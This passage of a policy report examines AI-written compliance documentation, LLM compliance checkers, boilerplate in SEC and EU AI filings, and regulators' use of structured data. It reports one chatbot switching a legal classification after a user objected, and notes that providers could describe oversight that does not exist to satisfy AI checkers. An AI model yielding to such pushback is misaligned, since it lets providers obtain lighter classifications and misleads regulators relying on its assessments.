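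The measure of completeness is also generous, because it counts any non-empty field as complete, however vague the contents. Language models also wrote the reference cards, and two human annotators gave samples of them average scores between 3.7 and 4.5 out of 5. The winning Qwen model had selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have made its own cards more similar to them.

### A faithful card that is wrong

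The AI Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date, a task that Golpayegani and colleagues list as hard to manage. The loan model from the earlier sections shows how a card can be out of date even if it copies its sources correctly. The provider tests version 3.2 on 14 September and saves a report of the results that doesn't mention the version number. On 20 October the provider retrains the model on newer applications and releases it as version 3.3 without repeating the test. On 1 November a language model writes a card from the files in the project folder. It takes the version number, 3.3, from the settings file and the accuracy from the test report on version 3.2.

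| | Test report of 14 September | Card of 1 November | What version 3.3 would score on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Not stated | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Group A (8,000 applications) | 94.3% | 94.3% | 96.3% (7,704 correct) |
| Group B (4,000 applications) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 81.0% (3,240 correct) |
| All (12,000 applications) | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% (10,944 correct) |

Every entry on the card matches the file it cites, so a jury like the one in the model card study would probably pass it. But version 3.3 gets 760 of group B's applications wrong, while the card implies 600. An official who tested the new version's overall accuracy would get 91.2 per cent and might still conclude that the card was right.

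A validation rule could catch this if the test report had to include the version number, because the rule could then compare the report's 3.2 with the card's 3.3. (Paul and Nandy's framework similarly compares a chatbot's current library with the one on file.) A language model might also flag that the test is older than the release. Either check would show that the figure is out of date, but a person, or an AI agent with access to the loan model, would have to rerun the test to get the correct figure.

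Toma and colleagues found a real case of this kind. The model card Gemini wrote for Whisper-large-v3, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, states that the model splits sound into 80 frequency channels, and cites the research paper. The paper does give 80, but it predates the third version, whose settings file gives 128. The jury also had the settings file, and without it would have had no reason to object.

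Some of the other faults can be sorted in the same way. BLOOM is a large open language model.

| | Matches the cited source | Doesn't match the cited source |
|---|---|---|
| True of the model | An ordinary correct entry | BLOOM's card gives the right vocabulary size, 250,880, but one of its two citations is to a paper that gives 250,680 |
| False of the model | Whisper's 80 channels | A dataset size copied wrongly |

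A check against sources finds the faults in the right-hand column, including one that would not mislead anyone about the model, but it tends to miss the false entry in the left-hand column.

### Asking AI what a draft leaves out

Companies can also use AI to check a document against the law. In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) turned Annex IV of the AI Act and the articles it refers to into 65 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the documentation includes instructions for users. Two of the researchers then wrote technical documentation for two systems based on IBM tutorials, one that approves credit and one that predicts medical spending. The first drafts lacked about half of the required information, so they were a good test of whether a tool could find gaps.

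ChatGPT 3.5 rated both drafts fully compliant and was right on about half the questions, roughly what it would have scored by answering yes to every one. ChatGPT 4 was right on about 70 per cent. DoXpert, a tool built on ChatGPT 4, reached 82 and 83 per cent. It searches the document for the paragraphs most relevant to each question, then has ChatGPT answer from those paragraphs alone or indicate that it can't.

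The researchers used DoXpert's answers to fill the gaps, and the credit file grew from 10 pages to 21. Three legal experts then answered the same 65 questions about the finished files. DoXpert's answers matched the majority view on 97 per cent of the questions for the credit system and 85 per cent for the medical one. But the experts answered yes to nearly everything, so a tool that always answered yes would have scored 94 and 82 per cent, only three points lower in each case.

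| | Credit system | Medical system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the experts answered yes | 61 | 53 |
| DoXpert also answered yes | 61 | 52 |
| Questions the experts answered no | 4 | 12 |
| DoXpert also answered no | 2 | 3 |

The experts found 16 remaining gaps, and DoXpert recognised five of them. The researchers had already fixed the gaps DoXpert had flagged, so those left were bound to be difficult for it. But a provider would use the tool in the same way, revising until it flagged nothing more, and would then have little idea how many faults remained.

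One of the revisions shows how easily text can satisfy such a tool. DoXpert reported that the credit file had no assessment of human oversight, which Article 14 of the Act requires. Sovrano and colleagues added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight, and DoXpert changed its answer to yes. The credit system was a research prototype, so presumably nobody was carrying out that oversight. Adding the paragraphs was enough for their study, which tested whether tools can find missing text. But a provider in a hurry could also describe oversight that a real system doesn't have.

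These versions of ChatGPT are several generations old, and the checklist follows a pre-adoption draft of the Act. ChatGPT 4 also did badly on the finished files, often answering no when the experts answered yes. It missed a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider formally states that the system complies. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the disagreement among the lawyers is a more lasting problem. At least one of the three dissented on 22 per cent of the questions for the credit system and 32 per cent for the medical one, mostly over how much detail is enough.

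### Documentation for systems that don't exist

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on the harder question of whether the system described in a document complies with the Act. Hardly any technical documentation is public, so they had GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap language model, invent examples in three steps.

First, the model made up a system for each of eight high-risk uses, including job hiring, exam monitoring and credit scoring. It then wrote three "compliance profiles" per system for each of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Each profile specified whether the system should breach the article and, if so, how. To give an invented example, a hiring system might keep a record of its decisions but delete it after a week. About a third of the profiles described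 a compliant system, and the rest described a breach. Finally, the model wrote 120 excerpts of documentation, one for each profile, in the voice of a provider trying to show that it complies.

Six people with legal training, working in groups of three, scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply. Ten language models then scored the same excerpts. The table compares four of the models with the median expert.

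| Model | Same score as the experts | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| o3 mini | 44% | 54% | 2% |

Gemini came within one point of the experts on all but seven excerpts, which is close enough to help decide which files to read first. The direction of the errors matters as much as their number, because an authority that relied on o3 mini would let through systems that its own lawyers would question, while one that relied on Gemini would more often investigate systems that were fine. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh made its scores less generous on average but moved them further from the experts' scores.

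The models in the test date from 2025, and newer ones may agree with the experts more often. But the experts didn't always agree with each other. On one excerpt about risk management in credit scoring, two gave a 5 and the third gave a 1. Their overall level of agreement was 0.65, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Marino and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the subjectivity of legal judgement and the lack of court rulings and technical standards. Even a model that always matched the median expert would give opinions that other lawyers could reasonably dispute.

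The test also doesn't measure whether AI can establish the facts about a system. An invented hiring system exists only in its documentation, so if the excerpt says that staff review every rejection, they do. With a real system, the same sentence may be false, and a model that reads only the file cannot check it. The scores therefore measure only how well AI applies the law to the facts it is given.

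The legal experts also rated how plausible each excerpt was as something a large European company might give its assessor, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. This is good evidence, for short passages of prose, that AI makes a convincing imitation cheap, as the earlier example of careful and careless providers assumed. Producing the excerpts took some skill at first. With short instructions, the model produced crude and obvious violations, so the researchers improved the instructions with help from some of the experts. After that, each new excerpt cost very little.

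The experts had no genuine files to compare the excerpts with, so the ratings don't show whether they could tell real documentation from fake. Each excerpt also dealt with a single article, and a complete file would be harder to invent.

### Compliance checkers on the market

A small company without a lawyer may turn to a free online compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them. Only two, both chatbots, rely on AI. Eight are questionnaires that follow fixed rules, and the other two analyse technical material such as test results or model documentation. The study therefore provides evidence mostly about automated compliance advice in general, and little about language models.

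Most of the tools help a company classify its system, but far fewer deal with what the company must do next.

| Subject in the AI Act | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 10 |
| Whether a system is high-risk | 10 |
| Technical documentation | 5 |
| Record-keeping | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
| Registration in the EU database | 3 |

A questionnaire works well for classifying a system because a few answers can determine the category, whereas judging a company's records or security requires evidence. A tool offered only for classification doesn't need to do more than give a category, but users may mistake that category for a full assessment.

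Tao and colleagues then ran six scenarios through the eight questionnaires, including a tool that ranks job applicants and an email spam filter, which produced 48 reports. On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in a report contained a qualifying word such as "may" or "likely", compared with between 13 and 23 per cent in collections of scientific writing. Some caution is unavoidable, since the legal answer often depends on facts the questionnaire doesn't cover. A more useful report would name the missing fact and explain how the answer depends on it.

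The reports also gave few practical steps. Of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", only 52 gave an instruction that a user could carry out. This standard is strict because it excludes statements of legal duty, which made up most of the other sentences. If those count as guidance too, only 15 per cent of the sentences contain no guidance.

None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent, so a badly worded question can lead an honest user to the wrong result. One questionnaire classifies any system with "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, although the ban concerns its use by the police in public places. A private company that uses the technology has to tick a box denying it before it can continue.

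The chatbots let users describe a system in their own words, but their answers are less stable. From the same description, one chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when using GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when using GPT-5. A company that relied only on the first answer might have dropped a lawful product, and switching models again could alter the classification. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The user was right in that case, but a provider that wanted a lighter category could push back in the same way to get one.

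Tao and colleagues warn that such tools may give companies a false sense of compliance. They didn't study any users, so they can't say how often this happens, and they didn't measure how many of the 48 reports were legally correct. Six of the eight questionnaires carry a disclaimer. Still, the most popular tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, and people who need a free checker are often the least able to spot its mistakes. Another questionnaire gives each system a compliance score, apparently calculated from the user's own answers, so a provider could raise the score by changing its answers without changing the system.

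## Does template reuse drain filings of information?

A filing can be accurate but useless to an official. If 300 providers each write that they regularly monitor their systems for bias, all 300 sentences may be true, but an official can't use them to decide which provider to inspect. Sceptics expect templates and language models to make most filings like this. Supporters of structured filing reply that common wording makes real differences easier to find. Both sides expect filings to become more alike, so a high similarity score doesn't show which side is right.

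### Measuring how much two filings share

Researchers usually measure reuse by splitting texts into words or short word sequences and counting how many the texts share. Suppose a provider writes in 2026, "We test the model every month and have found no group with accuracy below 90 per cent." In 2027 it changes only "no group" to "one group".

Each version has 17 words and therefore 14 overlapping four-word sequences, beginning with "We test the model" and "test the model every". The changed word falls in four of them, so the two versions share ten sequences and contain 18 different ones between them. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared items divided by the number found in either text, is 10/18, or 0.56.

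Other measures give different answers for the same pair. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018), a study of US company reports, uses Jaccard similarity on single words and cosine similarity, which also accounts for how often each word occurs. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) calls a sentence "sticky" if it contains any eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report.

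| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, four-word sequences | 10 shared out of 18 | 0.56 |
| Jaccard, single words | 16 shared out of 18 | 0.89 |
| Cosine, single words | 16 ÷ (√17 × √17) | 0.94 |
| Stickiness | The first eight words are unchanged | All 17 words count as repeated |

The scores rise further when the sentence is part of a longer text. In a section of 1,000 words with no other changes and no repeated sequences, the two versions would share 993 of 1,001 four-word sequences, a similarity of 0.99, even though the one changed word is what an official most needs to see. The measures can also disagree badly. In the reports that Cohen and colleagues studied, cosine similarity had a correlation of only 0.19 with a simple count of edited words.

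A low overlap score also proves little about how much information a filing contains. "We are committed to fairness and monitor our systems on a regular basis" shares no four-word sequence with "Fair treatment is a priority for us, and our systems undergo regular monitoring", but an official learns nothing more from the second. People copying a template seldom rephrased it, but a company can use a language model to rephrase every filing at almost no cost. Measures designed to detect human copying will therefore probably understate how much machine-written filings have in common.

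In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured specificity instead. Their software counts the names of people, places and organisations, plus dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and divides the total by the number of words. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has two names in nine words, while "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" has none in ten. The scores correlated at 0.51 with ratings by accounting students, which is respectable for such a simple count. But the software counts names whether or not they are relevant to a risk, so a company could raise its score by adding its postal address.

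### How annual reports filled up

Dyer and colleagues examined 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 US companies for 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The number of words in sticky sentences roughly tripled, as did the number in boilerplate sentences, which they define as those containing a four-word phrase that at least three-quarters of companies used that year. Both definitions are broad, since one stock phrase is enough for the whole sentence to count. Because the reports more than doubled in length, the share of words in each type of sentence rose by only about 40 per cent.

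Names, dates and amounts became rarer per thousand words, but companies don't seem to have removed them. After allowing for differences between companies, the researchers estimate that the number of specific terms per thousand words fell by about 0.74 a year. That is a fall of 12 or 13 over 17 years, against an average of 52. Because a typical report had twice as many words in 2013 as in 1996, it would still contain more specific terms in total, though readers had to find them among more padding.

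Nearly all the extra length came from three subjects on which regulators had introduced new requirements: fair values, internal controls and risk factors. The SEC began requiring a risk section in annual reports in 2005. High-risk companies had already been discussing their risks at length. Low-risk companies had less to report but still added a good deal of text, which was more generic, more repetitive and harder to read. The fair-value requirement worked better. Companies with many intangible assets, for which the subject matters most, added more than twice as much text as companies with few.

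Some boilerplate, then, comes from asking every company the same question, including those with little to say. An AI form could reduce it by letting providers mark a field as not applicable and explain why. Dyer and colleagues didn't test whether the reports became less useful, and they note that standard wording could make anomalies easier to spot. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also advised caution about drawing strong conclusions from any one of their findings.

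Hope and colleagues come closer to measuring usefulness. They found that share prices moved more, up or down, in the three days around a filing when its risk section was more specific. To check whether their scores were just picking out a certain type of company, they matched the scores from 2006 reports with market reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory, and found that the link disappeared. They also studied Morgan Stanley analysts, who had to give an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation for each company. The gap between the two reliably predicted later price movements only for companies whose risk sections were specific.

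Companies that spent more on research wrote less specific filings, and the price effect appeared only among those that spent little. Hope and colleagues interpret research spending as a sign that a company has secrets competitors could exploit. AI developers spend heavily on research, so some would write generic text even without a template.

### Why a company might prefer the standard wording

Generic text can also protect a company better in court. US law gives a company some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if it properly warned investors of the risks. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) draws on more than 500 court opinions and finds that judges were less likely to reject warnings that were long and unspecific. A specific warning covers fewer possible problems. One court accepted a company's wording because it was "virtually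 identical" to language an appeals court had approved.

SEC staff seem to have encouraged conformity too. Companies whose risk sections resembled others in their industry were less likely to receive a comment letter about them. Official guidance is to avoid boilerplate, and SEC staff have objected to it in individual cases. Hope and colleagues quote a letter in which staff called a risk factor from Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, "too broad and generic". But a reviewer who reads dozens of filings from one industry will naturally use the usual answer as a standard. An unusual filing then attracts attention, whether the company has been careless or especially frank.

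This correlation counts against the view that checking keeps text specific, because the SEC may have rewarded similar wording. It could also arise because a company with unusual risks needs unusual wording and gives the SEC more to ask about. The researchers controlled for the subjects that companies discussed, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. Audit firms help spread the accepted wording. A director at one of the four largest told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of risk disclosures, and of the SEC's comments on them, for clients to use.

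### When copying makes a change stand out

In its annual report for 2008, the medical company Baxter International warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump. In the next report, filed on 23 February 2010, it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price didn't react. Two months later the New York Times reported that US regulators were tightening their rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20 per cent in about two weeks. Baxter's earlier reports had changed little from year to year, so an investor who compared these two reports could easily have found the new words.

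Baxter is the main example in *Lazy Prices*, and the pattern holds across US companies from 1995 to 2014. Cohen and colleagues simulated buying shares in the companies that had changed their reports least and betting against those that had changed them most. This would have earned up to 7 per cent a year more than standard measures of risk can explain. When they looked only at changes to the risk section, the figure was over 22 per cent. Of all the changes, 86 per cent were negative in tone. The effect was weaker where many investors had downloaded the current and previous reports together, which is consistent with other investors missing the changes because they didn't compare the reports.

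So the section that Dyer and colleagues found to be full of boilerplate was also the one in which changes were most valuable. Information theory explains how both can be true. The information in an answer, measured in bits, depends on how likely the answer was:

information = −log₂(probability of that answer)

If 98 per cent of companies repeat a passage each year, a repeated passage carries about 0.03 bits of information and a changed one about 5.6. The average is only 0.14 bits, so anyone who sampled a few reports would think the passage uninformative. Bits measure how surprising a change is, which may differ from how important it is, but the share prices suggest that these changes were often important.

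This is the best defence of templates, but it works only if companies leave the text unchanged until something happens and then update it. US companies have good reason to add bad news, because shareholders can sue them for omitting it. Few outsiders will see the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system, so its provider risks less by leaving an out-of-date sentence in place.

Language models could also make the comparison less useful. Suppose 100 providers update their files. Five disclose a new problem, six polish a sentence or two, and the other 89 copy last year's text. Comparison software will flag 11 files, five of which matter. If every provider instead has a language model rewrite its whole file, the software will flag all 100. The regulator could use its own model to compare meanings instead of words, provided that model can reliably distinguish "no group" from "one group".

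### Model cards: blank, then automatic

Unlike company reports, which are compulsory, model cards on Hugging Face are mostly voluntary. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used keywords to identify which sections developers had filled in on 32,111 cards from October 2022.

| Section of the card | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
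| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described what they had done and left out how well it worked. A training section can come straight from the settings, but an evaluation requires running tests. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89 per cent of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production", compared with 12 per cent across all cards. Popular models have fuller cards, but also more of the protective wording found in annual reports.

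Copied wording can mislead a researcher, as the environmental impact section shows. Of the 639 cards with this section, 542 contained text that exactly matched the template of a tool used to build the model. These tools fill in the carbon emissions from training, so the figure varies from model to model even though the sentence stays the same. A similarity measure would still class these passages as the emptiest on the site. Liang and colleagues welcome the automated reporting, reasonably, since hardly anyone was writing the section by hand.

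Other copying is harder to defend. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) drew on the 10,000 most downloaded models a year later and found that most of the cards were incomplete and some were copies of other cards with minimal changes. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90 per cent of 100 cards, which is more encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that practice on the site has improved. Only about a fifth of those cards covered interpretability, or how far people can understand the model's workings.

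Many models on the site are modified versions of earlier ones. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg's *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced this ancestry among nearly two million models and found that cards tend to become shorter from parent to child and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A short card is defensible if it refers readers to the parent's card for what hasn't changed. But further training can alter a model's behaviour, so a list of limitations copied from the parent may no longer be accurate.

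Developers have some reason to write more. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each, and the models' weekly downloads rose moderately compared with those of similar models. A provider that sends a form to an authority gets no such reward for detail.

### Training-data statements under two laws

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI's first statement revealed only that copyright may cover some of its training data and that some is in the public domain. Anthropic's was similar. Goodwin thinks both companies wrote their statements to satisfy the law without revealing details of individual datasets that they regard as trade secrets. OpenAI's description would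 be true of almost any large collection of text from the internet, which makes it boilerplate even if nobody copied it.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites an argument by Guha and colleagues that AI disclosure rules can be easy to adopt without giving consumers any protection they can act on. The argument fits this case well.

The EU's template requires firmer answers, at least in some places. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compared the summaries for 11 models from seven providers, including three open models from smaller developers (Apertus from Switzerland, Bielik from Poland and Hugging Face's SmolLM3).

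| Field | What providers answered | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available datasets | All tick yes | No |
| Amount of text | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, Meta's Muse Spark and SmolLM3 all choose the top band | Only from smaller or older models |
| Kinds of data | Google, Meta and OpenAI add images, audio and video; the open models use text only | Yes |
| Data from users | OpenAI and Meta tick yes; Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 tick no | Yes |

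The field for the amount of text stopped being useful even without template reuse. Its top band starts at 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), so a small open model can now fall in the same band as a leading commercial one. A number rounded to one significant figure would have stayed useful for longer. In the yes-or-no fields, a provider ticks the same box whether it licensed one dataset or a thousand, and nobody outside the company checks the answers.

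The prose fields have fared worse. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored the first five summaries they could find on up to 242 points each. Apertus got an A for transparency. The lowest grade, a D, went to a Phi-4 document that Microsoft hadn't labelled as its official summary. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". A web form with two buttons would have prevented this answer, but the template is a word-processor document, so a provider can type a sentence where the form expects a yes or a no.

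By August 2026 many more providers had published summaries, and the grades had dropped. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives mostly Cs for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most listed Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they used, so a publisher can't look up whether its pages were included. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content.

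The lab accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. Its grades depend on its own scoring system, which gives some questions more weight and treats optional details as compulsory, so a C doesn't prove a breach of the law. Four of the first five summaries came from smaller or open projects that published before enforcement began, which probably explains much of the drop. But the missing websites are a clear gap regardless of the scoring.

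In the lab's comparison of model families, Google covered a whole family with one document, even though it had trained the models in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral published a separate summary for each model, and these often revealed important differences. Like Baxter's reports, these near-duplicates are useful because a reader can compare two and see what changed.

Even a complete list of sources would leave out a lot. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that accountability also depends on the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset, which the current rules don't reveal. But reasons are hard to record in a tick box, and a prose field encourages answers like Microsoft's.

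### Forty explanations a second

The EU already runs an automated filing system far larger than any planned for AI. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms must send the Commission a structured statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict a user's content. The Commission has published these statements in a database since September 2023.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed the 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days in *The DSA Transparency Database*. That is about 41 a second, so software must be filling in the fields and reusing the explanations. Reuse is reasonable here because two people who post the same banned advertisement should get the same explanation, and a researcher can still learn from the dates, the categories and the number of cases.

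Trujillo and colleagues compared the structured data in the database with the platforms' own transparency reports and found a substantial share of it inconsistent, most of all for X, formerly Twitter. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) found in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* that X reported using no automated methods, while most decisions across the platforms were automated. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. The platforms may really differ that much, or they may count decisions differently, and the database alone isn't enough to tell which.

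One of the most common reasons platforms gave was that the content fell outside the scope of their service. Almost any violation fits that category, so it is a convenient default that explains little. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database had brought some gains in transparency but left platforms a lot of discretion over what to report.

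A default can do more damage in a structured field than in prose. If a programmer sets "automated decision" to "no" by default and never revisits it, the platform will send the same wrong answer millions of times, much as a company repeats a wrong tag from its first filing. Every statement will be complete and pass validation. The inconsistencies were visible because the platforms had also published separate reports on the same decisions, but there will often be no separate report to compare with an AI provider's file.

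The Commission has since introduced common templates for those separate reports, covering data from July 2025 onwards. They should make the two sources easier to compare. All three audits use data from 2023, so they can't show whether the platforms have become more consistent.

### Which fields survive reuse

A field is less likely to stay informative if an honest provider could give the same answer as everyone else, year after year. This matters more than how much of the wording is copied.

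| Kind of field | What reuse does to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement tied to one model version | Little, because the value changes even if the sentence doesn't | Carbon emissions on model cards |
| Yes or no on a point where providers differ | Little, until they all give the same answer | Training on user data |
| Scale or list with a catch-all option | Answers pile up in one place | Over 10 trillion tokens; "scope of service" |
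| Names of particular items | Little, but providers leave it blank or vague | Crawled websites |
| General description of a policy | Empties it, because the same words suit any provider | Disclaimers; legal compliance statements |

Regulators can strengthen some of the weakest fields by asking for a specific instance. For example, they could ask a provider when its staff last overruled a system, which decision they changed and why, rather than how staff oversee it. A provider whose staff have never overruled the system would have to enter "never", which an official could follow up. Identical wording would also be far more suspicious in two providers' answers to such a question than in two general policies. For the same reason, near-identical audit reports, such as those attributed to the compliance start-up Delve, are more worrying than near-identical privacy policies.

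A form could also ask what has changed since the last version. Copying last year's answer would be riskier here, because it would normally be wrong this year. Cohen and colleagues found that investors took in new information more easily when a company drew the comparison itself, with phrases such as "compared to last year". Dyer and colleagues suggest linking to repeated text instead of printing it again, so that new parts are easier to find. Providers could still give answers as vague as the "bug fixes and performance improvements" listed in phone app updates, unless the form asks them to name the component they changed and the test they repeated afterwards.

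## Do regulators use what is filed?

Officials can follow up a revealing answer only if someone reads it or software flags it. Regulators rarely publish which filings they have opened, so most of the evidence is indirect. SEC staff have described their own work, and researchers have counted the letters SEC staff send to companies and the files the public downloads. The evidence on AI filings comes from a New York audit and four months of enforcement in Brussels.

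### What SEC staff report

Congress requires the SEC to report twice a year on how it uses machine-readable data. In the June 2026 report, SEC staff say the data contributed to five enforcement actions. One was a 2023 case against the Colombian financial group Grupo Aval and a subsidiary. The other four, in October 2024, were against Avaya, Check Point, Mimecast and Unisys over what they had told investors about cybersecurity. Staff write that the violations would have been much harder to detect and pursue without the data. But the SEC brings several hundred actions a year, and staff list none after October 2024 that used the data.

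Staff also don't explain what the data revealed. In the Grupo Aval case they write only that investigators used it during the investigation, which could mean anything from finding the first clue to routinely checking the accounts. The four cybersecurity cases concerned a hack that came to light in December 2020, but the SEC didn't adopt its rule on tagging cybersecurity disclosures until July 2023. Investigators therefore can't have found the misleading statements through those tags, although other tagged data may have helped.

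The report gives more detail about everyday work.

| Part of the SEC | Uses it reports |
|---|---|
| Corporation Finance, which reviews company reports | Sorts and compares companies using data from the cover page; checks tags and writes to companies about errors |
| Investment Management, which oversees funds and their advisers | Finds errors, and funds with particular holdings or risks; may pass signs of violations to examiners and Enforcement |
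| Office of the Chief Accountant | Searches by tag and keyword to see how companies apply accounting rules; looks for auditors concentrated in one industry |
| Enforcement | Analyses one company's accounts or compares many companies |
| EDGAR, the electronic filing system | Checks many filing-fee calculations automatically |

Staff have three in-house programs for analyzing filings. Filer Profile highlights figures that may indicate high risk. The Financial Statement Query Viewer compares filings and tracks changes in a company's footnotes from one period to the next. iView can pick out custom tags and sort amounts by scale, which helps staff find two common errors in tagged accounts.

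These uses are plausible, but staff are describing their own programme and give no figures for how often it changes a decision. Useful figures would include how many reviews began with a warning from Filer Profile and how many such warnings staff examined and dismissed. Some of the work is also circular, since staff use tags to find faulty tags, which improves the data but doesn't directly protect investors. The fee check is the clearest saving, because software now does sums that staff used to verify by hand.

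### A natural experiment with comment letters

The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance must review every listed company's reports at least once every three years. Staff may read a whole report, only the accounts, or only the passages on one issue. If they find a possible violation or a gap, they send a comment letter, and the company normally has ten business days to answer. The division has about 400 staff. The SEC received 732,995 filings in 2020, or about 1,830 per staff member in the division, though many need no review.

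If structured data makes reviewing quicker, the same staff should find more to ask about. Xu (2024), in *Do Machine-Readable Disclosures Facilitate Regulatory Scrutiny?*, tested this using the staggered introduction of Inline XBRL. Companies with at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors had to switch for periods ending on or after 15 June 2019. Smaller companies had another year or two. For a year, SEC staff therefore received large companies' reports in the new format and most others in the old one.

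Xu used a method called difference-in-differences to compare the two groups over the year before the switch and the year after it, using 19,904 quarterly and annual reports. As an invented example, suppose letters to large companies rose from 20 to 38 per 1,000 reports, while letters to smaller companies rose from 25 to 28. The estimated effect of the new format would be the difference between the two increases, 18 minus 3, or 15 letters per 1,000 reports. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new format. Xu found no significant difference in their trends before the switch, which supports this assumption.

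After the switch, large companies' chance of receiving a letter rose by 52 per cent relative to other companies, according to Xu. The size of the effect depends on the calculation. A plain regression gives an increase of 1.5 percentage points, or 15 more letters per 1,000 reports, which is about 60 per cent of the sample average of 25. But the coefficient in Xu's main model is 1.074, which would normally mean that the odds of a letter nearly tripled (e^1.074 ≈ 2.9). All three results show an increase, and the 15 extra letters are the easiest to interpret.

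The letters to large companies also covered more topics, both accounting and non-accounting, which suggests that staff's complaints went beyond tags. Xu also reports that the letters arrived sooner, but that finding is doubtful because it rests on a negative coefficient in a Cox regression, a model of how long something takes to happen. Such a coefficient normally means a longer wait.

### Was it the format or the size of the company?

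Tags should help most where staff have the least time. Xu therefore compared companies whose financial year ends in December, the most common month and the SEC's busiest, with companies that report at other times. Xu also compared SEC offices responsible for many companies with offices responsible for fewer.

| Group | Estimated effect | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| December year-end | 0.95 | 5.2% |
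| Other year-ends | 0.66 | |
| Offices with many companies | 1.65 | 7.7% |
| Offices with fewer companies | 0.39 | |

Both gaps are in the expected direction, but neither meets the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance. The busy-season gap is weaker than its 5.2 per cent suggests, because the two estimates differ by only 0.29 and have standard errors of roughly 0.45 and 0.76, so the difference could easily be noise. The gap between offices is more persuasive, but Xu couldn't obtain the number of staff in each office, so an office with many companies may simply have more staff.

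A more serious problem is that every company in the early group was large, so anything else that led the SEC to write to large companies more often in the year after the switch would look like an effect of the format. That year ran to May 2020, for example, so it included the first months of the pandemic, which may have raised different questions about large and small companies.

Xu tried to rule this out in several ways. In one test, Xu found a jump in letters at the $700 million threshold. In principle, this test compares companies just above the threshold with similar companies just below it, but Xu used almost the whole sample and adjusted for size with fitted curves, so the result still depends on companies far from the threshold. In another test, Xu treated the switch as if it had happened in 2017 and found no effect, as expected.

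A third test excludes the large companies and treats medium-sized ones as if they had switched in 2019. The estimate should be close to zero, but it is 0.78, which is almost three-quarters of the main estimate, though not statistically significant. Some of the format's apparent effect may therefore be due to company size. Extending the data to four years halves the main estimate to 0.54, which is still significant.

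The smaller companies switched later, which could settle much of this. If letters rose for each group in the year it switched, company size would be a poor explanation.

Even if the whole effect is real, it came from improving a format that US companies had already used for a decade. An AI regulator moving from long PDFs to structured data would be making a larger change, but without the SEC's tools or experienced reviewers. More letters are also only a step towards better oversight, though the study of custom tags found that companies used fewer of them after the SEC asked questions.

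### Who else opens the files

Outsiders can do some of a regulator's reading. An analyst who finds an error in a company's accounts may publish it, and SEC staff can then follow up. EDGAR logs which files people request, so researchers can check whether outsiders use the tagged versions.

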